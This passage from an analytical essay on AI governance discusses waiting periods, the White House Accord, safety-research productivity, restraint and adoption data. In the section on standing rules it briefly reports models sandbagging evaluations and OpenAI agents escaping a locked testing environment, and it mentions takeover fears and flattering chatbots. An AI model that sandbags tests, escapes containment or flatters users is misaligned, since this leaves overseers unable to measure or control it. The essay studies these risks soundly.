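The actual delays would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. They also depend on how often new models arrive. If a company finishes a frontier model every four months, its researchers would lack the newest one for about an eighth of the time under a 14-day wait and three-quarters under a 90-day wait. If self-improvement cut the interval to one month, a 90-day wait would keep them about three models behind. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, without anyone having to measure the speedup. This is an advantage over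 rules that depend on an estimate of how much AI contributes to research.

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the gains since the last model that went through a wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, since a method that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more capable, but the AI Futures Project's publication rule would help.

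Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of the dozens already moved, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by about a quarter in six weeks. A delay of that length may matter a lot to a company's market position but give legislators very little time.

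Häggström compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. Amodei would presumably reply that the fog is thinning as researchers learn from current models. That reply depends on how much they can learn in 14 days or six weeks, which Amodei has not estimated.

### What the White House Accord requires

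On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A board committee should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

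None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and no capability threshold triggers a delay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

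The accord is not a substantive response by Liu's test, because it changes no enforceable obligation. Amodei wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his own, which is fair with regard to outside checks. But annual audits would probably satisfy the accord, while Amodei wants evaluators who work inside the company all the time. The accord's main value for pacing is that regular monitoring during training would produce some of the measurements needed for a speed limit.

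### A ceiling on risk with a deadline for development

Supporters of pacing usually promise that it will keep the danger below some level and that it will not delay development so long that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both without knowing safety productivity, which is how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. If the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows no milestone to fall more than 12 months behind the full-speed schedule, which limits the whole period to 30 months. Gan also sets a ceiling on the hazard rate, close to the AI Futures Project's 1 per cent a month.

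Without protection from safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Gan measures safety knowledge by how often it halves the hazard, so the laboratory needs

log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 halvings.

If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan uses as a benchmark. The laboratory then needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. It could still finish within 30 months if safety research were only 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the benchmark. Below that level, no policy would allow both promises to be kept. The true minimum is higher, because a laboratory that spends all 30 months on safety research never builds the final model.

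In Gan's solution, learn-then-replay, the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year. It then follows the full-speed development schedule, with every milestone delayed by exactly the time spent on safety. This is possible because computing power doubles every six months, so it is four times as large after a year. At full speed the laboratory would have spent half its computing power on capability research. A year later it can do the same research with an eighth, which leaves seven-eighths for safety or customers.

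At the benchmark productivity, a year spent only on safety research halves the hazard of every later model about four times, to about a seventeenth of its original level. The laboratory can achieve the rest of the reduction while it develops new models. Doing the research first helps because it protects all the models that follow. Later research might be more productive, since there are better models to study, but a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

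Gan finds that this policy works if safety productivity is within 21 per cent of the minimum that any policy needs, or about 0.7 times the benchmark. Even at that low productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

That loss looks moderate only because most of the five-year value comes near the end, when computing power is abundant and the models are much better. Customers lose all the value from the first two years. A real company would earn nothing from its models in that time, yet Gan assumes that its computing power keeps doubling every six months, so someone would have to keep paying for chips. If no new chips arrived during the learning year, the laboratory would again need half its computing power for capability research, leaving much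 less for safety.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research greatly reduces what customers lose under the policy. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the benchmark, the laboratory could stop learning after 7.5 months, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of the five-year value. So a government has good reason to pay for experiments that measure how quickly safety research works.

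Whether the laboratory can keep both promises depends much more on how productive safety research is than on how dangerous the final model is. If the model were twice as dangerous, the laboratory would need one more halving, or about three extra months of safety research. If safety research were half as productive, every halving would take twice as long, and the total would rise from 17 months to 34, which is past the deadline. In this model, people who debate pacing would do better to argue about how fast safety researchers make progress than about the probability of doom, which now takes up much of their time.

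Nobody has measured that in terms of hazard. Gan fitted the benchmark to judgments by the AI Futures Project and took the 75 per cent risk at full speed from one of the group's worked examples. This figure is an assumption of the model, so it is not evidence that AI is that dangerous. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10 per cent would divide all the hazards by about 13. The final model would then be only about four times over the ceiling, and six months of full-time safety research would be enough. Amodei thinks productivity has risen, but Gan notes that this does not give a regulator a number.

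Gan also assumes that knowledge from weaker models carries over to stronger ones. If a new model behaves in ways that earlier models never did, a year of research at the start may provide little protection, and it becomes less certain how much productivity the two promises require.

A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is must choose whether disappointing results should lead to more dangerous AI or a longer delay. Compute floors fix the dates of development, so if the research disappoints, AI arrives on schedule but is more dangerous. A risk ceiling limits the danger and lets the dates slip instead. A regulator who commits to both a ceiling and a deadline may have to break one of those commitments.

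### How restraint can go wrong

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that a wiser civilisation would restrain AI development quite a lot. He strongly favours having the option to do so, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that if opponents admit that humanity might survive some situations only by slowing down, their plan for those situations is to die. But he also sees several ways in which restraint could fail or make matters worse.

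Governments can control chips much more easily than ideas, because advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers, while a few people can improve an algorithm without anyone noticing. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes control becomes more useful. If 1 per cent of the world's computing power escaped and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, that 1 per cent could do as much after a little over four years as the world's entire supply could at the start. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with access to work logs, code and records of computing use. The inspectors could probably detect forbidden research in those companies, but not in a laboratory that nobody knew about.

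Restarting development is also harder than stopping it. Carlsmith calls the two decisions "green-lighting" and "red-lighting". To approve the next step, an international body would need to understand the model and its safety case, which he thinks would be difficult unless the participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Governments could agree to stop first and settle the conditions for restarting later. But if some development continues despite the halt, they may have to settle those conditions quickly.

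Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power. A body that decides who may build the strongest AI has a great deal of power, and international restraint tends to concentrate development in fewer hands. Society might avoid an AI that escapes control and still end up with a small group of officials in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Restraint could also let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly designed slowdown that burdened people heavily without making them visibly safer might discredit later attempts.

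He also mentions overhangs, the progress that builds up behind a restriction and arrives all at once when it ends. Gan's scenario shows roughly how large an overhang could be. After a year the laboratory has four times as much computing power, and it keeps to the old schedule only because it limits capability research to an eighth of the total. If the rule ended with the learning year and the laboratory went back to using half for that research, it would do the research about twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause. A regulator that imposes a pause should therefore decide in advance how companies may resume.

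The seriousness of these dangers varies by design. A full pause creates the largest overhang, and a risk cap gives assessors and officials the most discretion. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days creates little of either, because companies keep training models and officials mainly check dates and records of use. It is probably the easiest limit to start with, and a government could lengthen it if safety research needed more time.

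## The argument that governance cannot keep pace regardless of effort

One argument is that institutions will fall behind even if officials are competent, honest and well funded, because technology can keep speeding up while institutions cannot. Most proposals for pacing or for faster rules assume instead that institutions can respond in time if they try hard enough. For example, a government can lengthen a waiting period only if it notices in time that safety researchers need longer.

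### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Changes in AI capability that matter to society arrive at ever shorter intervals.
2. Institutions need some minimum time to respond to a change, and no effort can remove it.
3. Each change needs a fresh response.
4. Development does not wait for the response.

Therefore, from some point on, each change arrives before institutions have dealt with the last one, and protection falls further and further behind.

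In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) come close to stating the whole argument. They imagine every discovery and invention made between 1925 and 2025 squeezed into ten years. People could not think, learn and talk ten times as fast to match, and many institutions would still work to fixed timetables. They compare this to technology keeping its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude that decision-makers would struggle to keep up and should prepare now, though they don't conclude that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

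The argument needs all four premises. If the intervals stay the same length, a fast enough institution can keep up. If response times can shrink without limit, they can shrink along with the intervals. If existing rules already cover a new ability, nobody has to write new ones. If developers have to wait for a response, no change goes without one.

Even with all four, the conclusion that governance cannot keep pace does not establish that catastrophe will follow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safeguards may have enough margin to absorb a widening gap between capability and control, and that a gap may already be unsafe even if it has stopped growing.

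### A worked example of shrinking intervals

Suppose the first interval between important changes lasts 12 months and each later interval is a quarter shorter than the one before. These numbers are invented. The table shows whether an institution finishes responding to one change before the next arrives.

| Interval | Starts in month | Length in months | 6-month response | 3-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
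| 1 | 0 | 12 | in time | in time |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | in time | in time |
| 3 | 21 | 6.8 | in time | in time |
| 4 | 27.8 | 5.1 | late | in time |
| 5 | 32.8 | 3.8 | late | in time |
| 6 | 36.6 | 2.8 | late | late |

Halving the response time from six months to three would be a major achievement for any government, but it would postpone failure by only about nine months. Even an instant response would gain only about 20 months over the six-month one, because the intervals add up to 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months however many there are.

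No real technology can go through infinitely many changes in four years, so the intervals between changes must stop shrinking at some point. If they settle at four months, an institution that responds in three months can keep up indefinitely, while one that takes six months never will. Effort is useless only if the intervals become shorter than the fastest response time anyone can achieve.

Slowing the acceleration helps more than speeding up the response. If each interval were only a tenth shorter than the last, a six-month response would keep up until month 63 instead of month 28. This gain of almost three years is about four times what the government would get by halving its response time.

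An agency can also fall behind when changes arrive at constant intervals, but extra staff can solve this problem. Suppose changes arrive every six months and the agency needs nine months to deal with each. If it handles one at a time, it deals with four in three years while six arrive, and its backlog keeps growing. With two teams taking turns, it deals with every change nine months after it appears, so the delay stays constant. Protection therefore doesn't fall further behind just because a response takes longer than the interval between changes. That happens only if the intervals shrink or the agency has too few staff.

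### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The record so far does not show the intervals shrinking steadily. METR's doubling time fell from more than six months to about four around 2023 or 2024, and the evidence of a further fall since then is much weaker. If that was a single step, the intervals are now constant and the argument's first premise is false. But Lorica reports that METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The premise therefore depends on forecasts, above all about whether automated AI research will set off an intelligence explosion.

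Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By autumn, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

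In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) quotes Toby Ord's objection that AI is starting to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that measurably improve a model and care little about theory. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define a measure that models cannot cheat. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

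He also paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, so AI might take it over. But the study covered only pretraining, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later stages of training.

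Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so a 12-month interval would shrink to two months. In the worked example, the intervals get that short after a little over three years, near the slow end of Patel's forecast.

Others expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

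Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself by using a fixed supply of computing power and data more efficiently, without the gains running out. If it can, Erdil says, ten years of progress might take about six months. A 12-month interval would then shrink to about 18 days, which is shorter than the nineteen-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

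Lambert (2026) is a different kind of sceptic, who expects fast progress but a less dramatic outcome. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. The weakness METR found in tasks that call for judgement fits his view. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where software can check the answer and is hard to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take.

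The optimistic and alarmed forecasts are less independent than they appear. Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which most of the best evidence is secret, and Thomas Larsen, who has worked with the AI Futures Project, helped Patel write his essay. The forecasts also describe different events, from automated AI research to full automation. Still, even Erdil's 10 per cent is a high probability for something that would overwhelm most institutions. It is a good reason to prepare for shrinking intervals, but it shows only that governance might not keep pace, not that it cannot.

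All these people are forecasting AI capabilities. If hospitals, firms and criminals take years to adopt them, the changes society has to deal with may arrive more slowly than the forecasts suggest.

### How much time a response must take

Every response takes some time, but effort can remove some causes of delay. Legal timetables are the easiest to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA's advisers met to consider it almost a month after Pfizer announced its final trial results, possibly because the FDA must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Congress could shorten the notice period for emergencies, though the 15-day rule would explain only about half of the delay.

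Deliberation is harder to speed up. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that liberal democracies designed their branches of government to work at different speeds. The legislature is meant to be slow, because its members have to hear opposing interests, argue and persuade each other before they pass laws that bind everyone, while the executive is meant to act fast. When society speeds up, power therefore tends to move from the legislature to the executive. The Commerce Department's action in June 2026 fits this pattern.

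Scheuerman argues that a government can respond faster than a legislature can deliberate, but that the response is then less democratic. So the minimum time depends partly on what people will accept as an adequate response and on how good they want the decision to be. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its historical speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

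The delay that is hardest to remove comes from ignorance of a technology's effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalls that a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

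Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related evidence dilemma. Collingridge was concerned with how hard it becomes to change a technology, while they are concerned with the mistakes policymakers make by acting too soon or too late. Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because some harms appear only in use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. A regulator who looked only at standard benchmarks would have missed this, because the models scored about the same as the more reliable ones.

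Access to a company's confidential information does not always allow firm conclusions either. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Collingridge's dilemma is harder to escape when a technology becomes entrenched quickly. If clear evidence of harm takes a year of use to appear and the technology becomes entrenched after five years, a regulator has four years to act on good information. If the technology becomes entrenched after ten months, the regulator must either act on weak evidence or undo something that people already depend on.

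Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Some AI systems are easy to correct. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them.

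The premise therefore holds for understanding a change and for democratic lawmaking, but not for stopping something. Officials with the right powers can order a halt in days, before they know how serious the danger is.

### Whether standing rules can cover new behaviour

The claim that each change needs a fresh response is easier to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a slow response does not show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. Liu similarly writes that governance lag in robotics "does not imply a regulatory vacuum". For example, a rule that lets AI agents connect only to systems their developer has listed applies however good the agents are at hacking, so nobody has to amend it when the models improve.

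If each rule in the worked example copes with four changes before officials have to replace it, successive rules last 33, 10 and 3 months. An institution that needs six months to replace a rule then keeps up until month 43 instead of month 28. That 15-month gain is larger than the gain from halving the response time, and an institution can do both. If the intervals between changes keep shrinking, standing rules delay the point at which the argument applies but do not defeat it.

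The reply is that a rule may still formally cover a model after the methods of enforcing it have stopped working. A limit on dangerous abilities depends on tests that can detect them. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models deliberately did worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a behaviour called sandbagging. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

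Rules that avoid such tests can also become outdated. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than legislators expected. Liability law seems more durable because it need not mention any particular technology, but a victim still has to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues think this is difficult when several companies built and deployed the system and it acted with little human oversight.

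AI might help people replace outdated tests, and if it did so as fast as it improves the models, the rules could keep up. So far, AI has sped up research at Anthropic but has not designed any evaluation that METR's staff found useful.

If rules become outdated faster as models improve, the benefit shrinks but does not disappear. Suppose the first rule lasts through four changes, as before, the second through two, and the third through only one. An institution that takes six months to replace a rule would then keep up until month 39, almost a year longer than if it had to respond to every change.

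Rules that limit what an AI system can reach probably last longer than rules that depend on measuring what it can do, because they do not rely on the model being honest. But they are not permanent either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a locked testing environment.

### Making development wait

The last premise is that development does not wait for governance. Rivalry between companies and countries gives developers a strong reason not to wait, but a law can require them to, for example through a safety gate that forbids the next step until the regulator has responded to the last one. The premise is false wherever officials can enforce such a gate.

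In the worked example, such a gate causes no delay during the first three intervals, because the regulator, which takes six months, finishes before the developer is ready. From the fourth interval on, the developer is ready first and has to wait. New abilities then arrive every six months, and each one gets a response.

The gate slows the developer down. Without it, the developer gets through ten intervals in about 45 months. With it, the developer needs 70 months if the regulator takes six months, and 52 if the regulator takes three. The tenth interval would take 27 days without the gate, but takes six months with the slower regulator.

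A gate therefore forces a trade-off between speed and caution only once the intervals between steps are shorter than the regulator's response time. From then on, each extra month the regulator takes delays the developer by a month. The example assumes that the developer is idle or doing harmless work while it waits. If it can prepare several steps at once, it may make up some of the delay once the gate opens.

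A gate also makes faster governance much more valuable. Halving the response time added nine months of protection when development did not wait, but with a gate it removes 18 months of delay over the same ten intervals. People who want AI to advance quickly would then have a strong interest in a well-staffed regulator, an interest they lack while developers can go ahead without one.

Companies have set gates of this kind for themselves. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until its safeguards met a set standard, and Meta said it would stop development at a critical level of risk. These promises are weak evidence that companies will pause development when a pause becomes expensive, because companies can rewrite them.

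Even a well-staffed regulator cannot speed up approval of the next model if nobody knows how to make it safe. Approval then takes at least as long as researchers need to solve that problem, which could be a very long time.

### Stop, adapt or do not regulate

People who believe that governance cannot keep pace draw three incompatible conclusions, none of which the argument supports on its own. Some want to stop development, some want to adapt to the gap, and some see no point in regulating at all.

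Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models behaving dangerously. He estimates a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence could overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending disastrously.

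Anyone who wants to stop AI development has to give up one of the argument's premises, because if development will not wait whatever governments do, governments cannot stop it either. Advocates of a stop must therefore mean that developers will not wait unless someone makes them, and they need evidence that someone can. They also need to show that the danger of going on outweighs the benefits people lose during the stop, and that researchers or governments can use the time. Christiano's condition helps with the last point, because securing a company's computers is a fairly definite task and outsiders can test whether it has succeeded. Alignment is much less definite. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and a pause that lasted until one worked might be very long. Erdil shares some of these worries but thinks it is too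 early to pause.

*Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, a United Nations University blog post, reports the view of Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He notes that the legal and corporate systems created after the Industrial Revolution took decades to stabilise, and thinks governing superintelligence will probably need a similar period of experiment and negotiation. He considers endurance and coordination more important than speed. Because governments are unlikely to agree on a single set of values, he would have them agree on procedures that keep AI systems auditable and controllable. His approach therefore relies on standing rules that last through many changes.

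Patient adaptation assumes that society can survive its mistakes and correct them. After the Industrial Revolution, legislators could learn from one factory disaster before the next kind of factory existed. If technology moves ten times as fast, thirty years of adaptation would have to cope with three centuries' worth of change at the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions that learn by trial and error over human lifetimes will be too slow for this. They prefer to do some of the adapting in advance, for example by removing rules that stop governments from using advanced AI and by working out early who may own resources in space. This avoids the minimum response time, because the work is finished before the change arrives. But it works only for changes that someone has foreseen, and people can miss a great deal, as the royal commission on the motor car did.

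The argument for not regulating at all is that rules always arrive too late, so they impose costs without protecting anyone. Rules do have costs, and UNU's post acknowledges that strict European rules can raise them for smaller firms.

A late rule can still be useful, because old AI abilities do not disappear when new ones arrive. If AI makes possible a new kind of fraud that remains profitable for ten years, and legislators take two years to respond, their rule still protects people for the other eight. It may protect more people than it would have at the start, since the models used for the fraud become cheaper and more criminals can use them.

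Anyone who rejects regulation therefore has to show that its costs exceed the benefits it brings after it arrives, or that something else will protect people better. Companies' self-interest is a doubtful substitute. As Bengio and colleagues point out, many of the people AI harms are not its customers, so a developer can lose little by neglecting them. This reasoning also assumes that society will survive any harm that occurs before the rules arrive. A late rule is worthless against a danger society could not survive, but that is a reason to stop development before the danger appears rather than to leave it alone.

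## Whether slow adoption gives institutions more time

The timeline in the four-premise argument is based on AI capability. But a new capability changes little until somebody uses it, and people and organisations change their habits slowly. If institutions only have to keep up with AI's effects, they may have years rather than the months one would expect from the capability curves.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

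### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that AI forecasts often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use an application, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new workflows, norms and laws. A method can improve suddenly, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

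Electricity is an example of how long adoption can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised and retrained their workers.

The risk of harm also slows the development and adoption of AI. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through similar practice and correction, but they took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed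 antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that society need not worry so much about the speed of AI development, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They think this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems.

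### The 2026 position and the case of medicine

Kapoor and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. On their chart of opinions, Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in the corner that takes AI's potential seriously but ignores the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics are there too, because they rely mainly on slowing capability. The opposite corner holds people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change", so they don't see slow effects as a reason to leave institutions alone.

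Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took six (invented figures), AI that found drugs ten times as fast would only cut the total from ten years to 6.4. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

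Clinical trials are slow partly because of legal requirements, so they act as a safety check as well as a bottleneck. Slow adoption in medicine gives institutions time because they already control it. This may not hold where no such laws exist, and reforms that shorten trials also leave regulators less time to notice problems. Regulators' workload can also grow even when trials are required. If laboratories find ten times as many promising drugs, somebody has to decide which to test, much as human reviewers now face a growing backlog of software flaws found by AI.

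### How quickly people and firms are adopting AI

The best current figures on AI adoption come from the United States. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence**”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers individual workers, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of executives.

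| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that did so | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saves | August 2026 | 2.1% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |

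The share of firms using AI was 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025, so it rose by about two-fifths in less than eleven months. At METR's rate, the time horizon of leading models grew more than fivefold over the same period. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but use is clearly spreading more slowly than ability is growing. Use among workers may not be rising steadily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported 45.2 per cent for May, and the August figure is almost the same as the November 2025 figure.

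The effects look smaller still. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) cites the Census Bureau's survey from last winter, in which 95.7 per cent of firms reported no change in employment from AI.

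The most relevant measure of adoption depends on the harm. Allen explains that most firms are tiny, while the largest 0.9 per cent employ 56 per cent of workers. A labour ministry that watched only the share of firms using AI would greatly underestimate how many people AI reaches. Measuring payments also gives a higher figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. Either many of those subscriptions go unused or the two sources cover different kinds of firm.

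Hours of use have a different weakness. They measure the time people spend with AI, so an agent that works alone all night adds almost nothing to the total. As firms give agents longer tasks, this measure could stay flat while AI does much more of the work.

There is also some evidence of fast adoption. According to Harvard's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute such comparisons because a chatbot costs far less than a computer did and many people use it only occasionally. Their objection is fair, but slow adoption by firms does not give institutions more time to deal with harms that require no change in how firms work. A person can start using an AI companion in a minute, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their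 users took most observers by surprise.

The 2025 essay also predicted that diffusion would remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Health care does not obviously fit this prediction, since 27.6 per cent of its firms used AI in early October, slightly more than the national average. However, the survey counts billing and marketing along with diagnosis, so it does not show how widely firms use AI for the tasks where mistakes are most serious. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried. In *Load-Bearing*, they argue that AI is rapidly becoming part of how American critical infrastructure works, and that adoption there is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that this could prove their optimism wrong, and said that the adoption rate of new applications should continue to be tracked.

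Extra time also does little good if institutions don't use it. Regulators have had many years to deal with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulators acted slowly. They think this is partly because researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, whereas the cause of a car crash is easy to trace.

### Attackers do not wait for the organisation chart

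Criminals can use AI without waiting for committee approval, retraining or a procurement contract. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They say their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, and that it never depended on slow diffusion.

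They doubt that controlling models can prevent misuse for long. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, because only the attacker knows the other steps of the attack. And models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. So they would make email filters, safer browsers and faster software repair the main defences, because these protect the targets of an attack. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

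Kapoor and Narayanan cite as precedent the automated tools for finding software flaws that predate language models. These tools were free and could search on a scale no human could match, and they mainly strengthened defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet was rougher in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The precedent is weaker for agents that can carry out a whole attack, because the earlier tools only found flaws and people still had to exploit them.

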